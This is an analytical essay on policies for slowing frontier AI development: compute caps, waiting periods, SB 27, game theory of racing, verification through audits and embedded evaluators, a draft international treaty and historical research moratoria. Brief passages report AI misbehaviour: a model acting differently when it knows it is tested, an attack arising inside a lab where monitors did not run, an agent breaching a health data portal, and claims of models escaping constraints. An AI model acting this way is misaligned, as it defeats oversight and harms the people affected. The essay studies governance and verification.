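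How good AI will become at research is the largest uncertainty. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to treat two kinds of research judgement separately. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which agents can practise because they soon find out whether they were right. The other is knowing whether a better test score means the AI is more useful, which is much harder to check. In this model, if both improve quickly and there is no slowdown, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If the second kind improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

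That 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table. A change in the assumptions would move the date both with and without a slowdown, so the estimated delays aren't necessarily off by 20 months. But a waiting period would probably achieve less if AI speeds up research more slowly, since keeping the old AI model for two months barely slows research when the new one is only slightly better. Both versions of the model also treat the growth of compute as fixed. If a slowdown discouraged investors from paying for new chips, the real delay would be longer.

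A 15% cap is a much harsher rule than a 60-day wait, so the table does not show that caps are better than waiting periods. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would use both if that were politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when new models arrive quickly and each is much better than the last.

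SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period for new models. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, and would cap the share of compute they use for that research. Developers would also have to wait a set time after the last change to a model's internal numbers before using it to automate their own frontier research. During the wait, they could train it further, test it, use it for safety work and sell access to it. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how much time it would gain. Lifland and colleagues hope, quite optimistically, for a year or so.

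They also found a serious loophole, which is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold could be better at research than the older, larger models a company would still be allowed to use. The cap may also take effect too late, in April 2027, since one member of the project thinks AI has an even chance of matching the best human AI researchers by May 2027. The bill would not require independent checks of companies' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect.

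## Whether rivals would comply, and how anyone could check

SB 27 would leave companies' compute reports unchecked for 18 months, so a company that obeyed the cap could fall behind one that only pretended to. The fourth premise of the case for slowing down is that a workable mechanism exists, but no mechanism will work for long if rivals expect each other to cheat. Whether they cheat depends on how much they fear disaster compared with losing the race, and on how much of each other's work they can see.

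### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to pace or race. A developer that pulls ahead gains 20 units, one that falls behind gains nothing, and each gains 10 if they stay level. The chance of a disaster that hurts both is 1% if both pace, 8% if one races and 12% if both race. Then

payoff = gain − chance of disaster × *D*

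where *D* is how bad the developer thinks a disaster would be. The table shows one developer's payoffs for three values of *D*.

| What happens | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 | *D* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| It races while its rival paces | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| It paces while its rival races | −8 | −16 | −24 |
| Both race | −2 | −14 | −26 |

At *D* = 100, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −2 each, when they could have had 9 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *D* = 200, a developer does best by doing the same as its rival, so each would pace if it were confident the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. At *D* = 300, pacing is better even if the rival races. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma ends when *D* passes 143, and the assurance game ends when it passes 250.

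In the assurance game, a developer at *D* = 200 should pace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same makes sense in this game. Neither side wants to cheat, so checks could be enough to bring about a slowdown.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the developers also need a way to respond to cheating. Suppose that whenever one catches the other racing, it starts racing too. At *D* = 100, a developer that cheats gets 12 if undetected and −2 if caught, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 21%. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, but they have to catch enough of them before the cheater builds up a decisive lead.

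Good checks matter more when developers strongly fear losing. If falling behind means losing 20 units instead of none, a developer at *D* = 200 needs to be 85% confident that its rival will pace, up from 33%. Agreement is also harder with more developers. If five developers each have a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is 59%.

Nobody knows which game the real developers are playing, and they may not all be playing the same one. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, which suggests a low *D*. Many of the employees who signed the July letter probably have a much higher one. Evidence about the danger can therefore make cooperation easier even if it doesn't improve inspection.

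### What an inspector can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop people from acquiring AI chips (GPUs) outside the agreement's control, find any that are already outside it, and make sure that nobody misuses or removes the chips under its control.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so doing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a data centre of that size, and the electricity company has to know about it. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments can also trace sales.

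A photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector needs records from inside the building or information from people who work there.

### Auditing a company's use of compute

Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures alongside their compute cap, and these would supply the records. Each entry in a company's log would list a job's chip time and details such as who ran it, which chip type, model and data it used, and whether the results fed into training. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs.

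An auditor could start by checking that a company's logs account for all of its chips' time. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs show 65 million hours of work and 5 million hours of idle time, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 2 million. Receipts from chipmakers and contracts with cloud companies would show how many chips to expect.

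Chips reported as idle need checking too. Larsen and Dean's example company reports that 7% of its compute is idle. If its capabilities R&D were capped at 15% of its compute and it secretly used the idle chips for more, it would exceed the cap by nearly half. Power meters could expose this, because a busy chip draws far more electricity than an idle one.

Finally, the auditor could look at a random sample of jobs. If the company has mislabelled 1% of them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job. But the auditor also has to recognise that the job is mislabelled, which is harder, since the same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities research.

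Most other limits would also need something like this scheme. Without a full account of a company's chips, nobody could tell whether it was observing a waiting period on some chips but not on others. Larsen and Dean also think a company could use audited figures to prove to its competitors that it had slowed down, which might encourage them to follow. In the assurance game, such proof could well have that effect.

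### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can see things that logs of chip time don't record. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Models may do their worst damage while the company is still using them internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and a model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. But OpenAI's own account of what happened in July supports it, since the company had not run its monitors on the test in which the attack began.

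Anthropic is trying embedded evaluation. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

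Evaluators could also examine facts that are too sensitive to disclose publicly, and publish a conclusion without revealing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some facts about its compute and training are commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

The public then has to trust the evaluator, but the arrangements so far give it little reason to. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but EconoTimes reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed left outsiders unable to check how METR had reached its conclusion. A rival deciding whether to slow down would probably want stronger assurance than this.

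Another weakness is that a company may pay its own evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company, and it approved accounts that turned out to be false. A tax on all frontier developers could pay for evaluators without letting any company choose its own. Anthropic also notes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

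### What stays hidden

A better training method can fit in a short document, which no satellite or power meter will detect. Monitoring researchers works better, up to a point, because few people can do frontier research and some of them would report a secret project. But AI agents weaken this safeguard, as they do the one against criminal plots, because a small team with agents can do the work of a large one and has fewer people who might talk. So the labour multiplier that makes a slowdown seem urgent also makes cheating easier to hide. Since the agents need chips, inspectors would have to shift from watching people towards finding hardware.

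Hardware gets harder to find as methods improve, because less of it is needed. A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, what takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, that drop would take two and a half years. The earlier example would then need about 320 chips instead of 32,000, and they would draw less than half a megawatt and could sit in an ordinary office building. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of compute at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". Every rule based on the size of training runs will eventually reach that point unless progress in methods slows too.

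A developer could also spread its work across several rented data centres, each too small to attract attention. Doing so makes training slower and more awkward, but it hinders running agents less, because separate copies need little contact with one another. Inspectors would need the cooperation of cloud companies in many countries to notice that all the work belonged to one customer.

### A draft treaty

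The most detailed proposal for an international agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Existing models would stay in use.

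The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is probably less than a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released early that year, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows.

Member countries would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, power use, inspections and whistleblowers, then move them into monitored sites. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside those sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 of these chips would need about five years to do 10^24 operations but only 18 days to do 10^22. So the rule would prevent anyone from quickly exceeding the upper limit in secret, but not from evading approval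 for smaller runs.

The treaty would also restrict research on better methods, because these would gradually make the limits on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

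Aguirre would rely more on the chips, which would report their total computing use to national authorities and to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the computing limit as methods improved. This would need fewer inspectors, but it requires secure reporting hardware that most existing chips lack. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access.

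The draft's penalties start with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a project. The threat of disruption might deter a small country, as the threat of attack has sometimes deterred countries from building nuclear weapons. But it would hardly be credible between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. For them, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed development, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. The treaty would therefore work between them only if inspections gave enough warning of cheating for the other side to respond.

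Scher and colleagues believed their draft treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but saw no political will to do so. They also warned that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Models that can break into a hardened company network already exist, so a 2027 version of the treaty would probably need to restrict those models too, making it more intrusive than the draft.

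### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI incidents, not limits on AI. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). During the visit, Xi called for safeguards (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

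In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue carries no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in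 charge of military AI*, 2026).

An incident channel is useful even though it verifies nothing. If each government hears about the other's accidents, both may take the danger more seriously, which would raise *D*. A channel also gives officials practice in dealing with each other before a crisis. But a government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel will work poorly unless domestic rules require companies to report incidents promptly. Australia's government, for example, learned of the OpenAI agent's breach of its health data portal about three months late.

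China's public statements on AI risk have become stronger. Its government called dialogue with the US an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and China has an obvious interest in encouraging the leading country to slow down. But the essay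 makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger.

A wider group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories included six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two countries that matter most to a slowdown, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the companies that matter most.

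### If China did not stop

Bessent is the most prominent opponent of slowing down on these grounds. In June he described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). This is a good argument against an open-ended American pause that China ignored. It is weaker against a limited slowdown, because the United States is ahead and could use some of its lead:

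time until China catches up = lead ÷ (China's speed − American speed)

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If Chinese companies continued at full speed while American ones slowed to half speed, the American lead would last a year; if American companies slowed only to 80%, it would last two and a half years. These estimates could be too long, since some of the gaps between Chinese and American models may have narrowed since 2025.

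China's speed also depends partly on America's. Chinese companies can train their models on American models' answers (distillation) or steal American methods. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies less to copy. If half of China's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in step with the American frontier, then halving America's speed would slow China to three quarters of its current speed. The six-month lead would then last two years instead of one. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying, and the dependence would end once Chinese companies caught up.

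Export controls on chips could make the lead last longer. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while it seeks an agreement with China on safety.

Those two aims partly conflict. Controls allow time for a slowdown, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that any agreement is a way to keep China behind. The more chips China makes itself, the less foreign governments will know about how many it has. The United States might eventually have to offer something in return for inspections, such as access to chips in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest similar benefits for countries that join their treaty.

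Even if Bessent is right about the stakes, his view does not rule out an agreement. In the game above, a country that fears falling behind still does better when both sides pace development, provided it also fears disaster enough and can check on its rival. He could, without contradiction, support much better verification while opposing any slowdown until it was ready.

### Who gains from a slowdown

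David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, usually at the expense of competitors or the public. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic has one of the best models and would benefit if nobody could overtake it.

A rule can protect large companies by being expensive to comply with. An audit that costs $10 million is 0.1% of a $10 billion research budget but 10% of a $100 million one. Exempting small developers, as SB 27 does, addresses this problem.

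A cap on the share of compute used for research can widen a leader's advantage. Suppose a leader has a million chips and uses 64% of them for capabilities R&D, while a challenger has 100,000 and uses 90%. The leader then has about seven times as many research chips. If both have to obey a 15% cap, the leader has ten times as many. Challengers often catch up by putting nearly all their compute into research, and an equal cap prevents that. Regulators could give smaller companies a higher cap, but then more companies could reach the frontier, which would make the slowdown less effective.

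Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher who would rather spread access to AI than slow it down, argues that a leader that keeps using its best model for its own research will widen its lead. Suppose the leader's private model doubles the speed of its research, while the best model available to a rival raises the rival's speed by half. After a year, the leader will have made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival 18. A pause that stopped training or public releases but not internal use would therefore benefit the leader most. Waiting periods partly address this problem, because they stop the leader from using its newest model on research for later ones.

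Who benefits from a rule depends on its details. Anthropic's support for regulation is a good reason to examine those details closely, but it does not show that the danger is invented. Anthropic's own training delay also hurts the company, and a waiting period would slow it more than a company with no new model to delay.

AI companies could try to avoid government rules by agreeing among themselves to pause, but competition law makes that risky. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust gases. Unlike that agreement,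 which harmed the public, an AI pause would aim to protect it, but it would still involve competitors agreeing to hold back a technology.

Companies have safer options. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did in November, and they can lobby together for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. A legal duty to slow down would avoid most of the problem and also bind companies that never wanted an agreement.

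### Earlier scientific moratoria

Scientists have stopped dangerous research before. The best-known case began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Two later moratoria covered viruses that researchers had made, or might make, more transmissible.

| Moratorium | What stopped | Compliance | How it ended |
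|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Some experiments that gave bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, or DNA from animal viruses | Voluntary, with no known breach | A conference at Asilomar, California, let most work resume under safety rules that matched the risk |
| H5N1 bird flu, January 2012 to January 2013 | Experiments that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals | Voluntary, with no known breach | Scientists resumed where governments had settled safety and funding rules |
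| Influenza, SARS and MERS, October 2014 to December 2017 | US government funding for work likely to make these viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals | 21 projects paused, 10 of which later got exemptions | The government set up a review process for such research |

All three were narrow, and none became permanent, which is some evidence against the claim that a pause on AI would never end. But a pause can outlast its first deadline, as when the bird flu researchers planned to stop for 60 days and stopped for a year. The 1974 moratorium is also a precedent for safety gates, because it ended with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments.

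The biologists had much less reason to cheat than AI companies do. A scientist gains little from an experiment they can't publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach, but an AI company can profit from a secret method for years. Most of the biologists also depended on a few public funding bodies that could punish violations, whereas frontier developers get money from investors and customers. In 1974 hardly any industry used recombinant DNA. Once there was money to be made, compliance became less reliable. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet certified as safe.

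Research was hard to classify under the 2014 pause, as it would be for auditors of AI research. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus research it was funding in Wuhan, and scientists and politicians still argue about whether that was right. The pause also applied only to research funded by the US government, so research with other funding could continue, just as an American limit on AI would not bind foreign companies.

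The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison for an agreement between rival powers than any of these moratoria. It came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. Western governments had no detailed account of the programme until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. A secret AI project of that size would be easier to find, because it would need large numbers of chips from a handful of manufacturers and enough electricity for a town. This will remain true only while frontier AI needs so much hardware.
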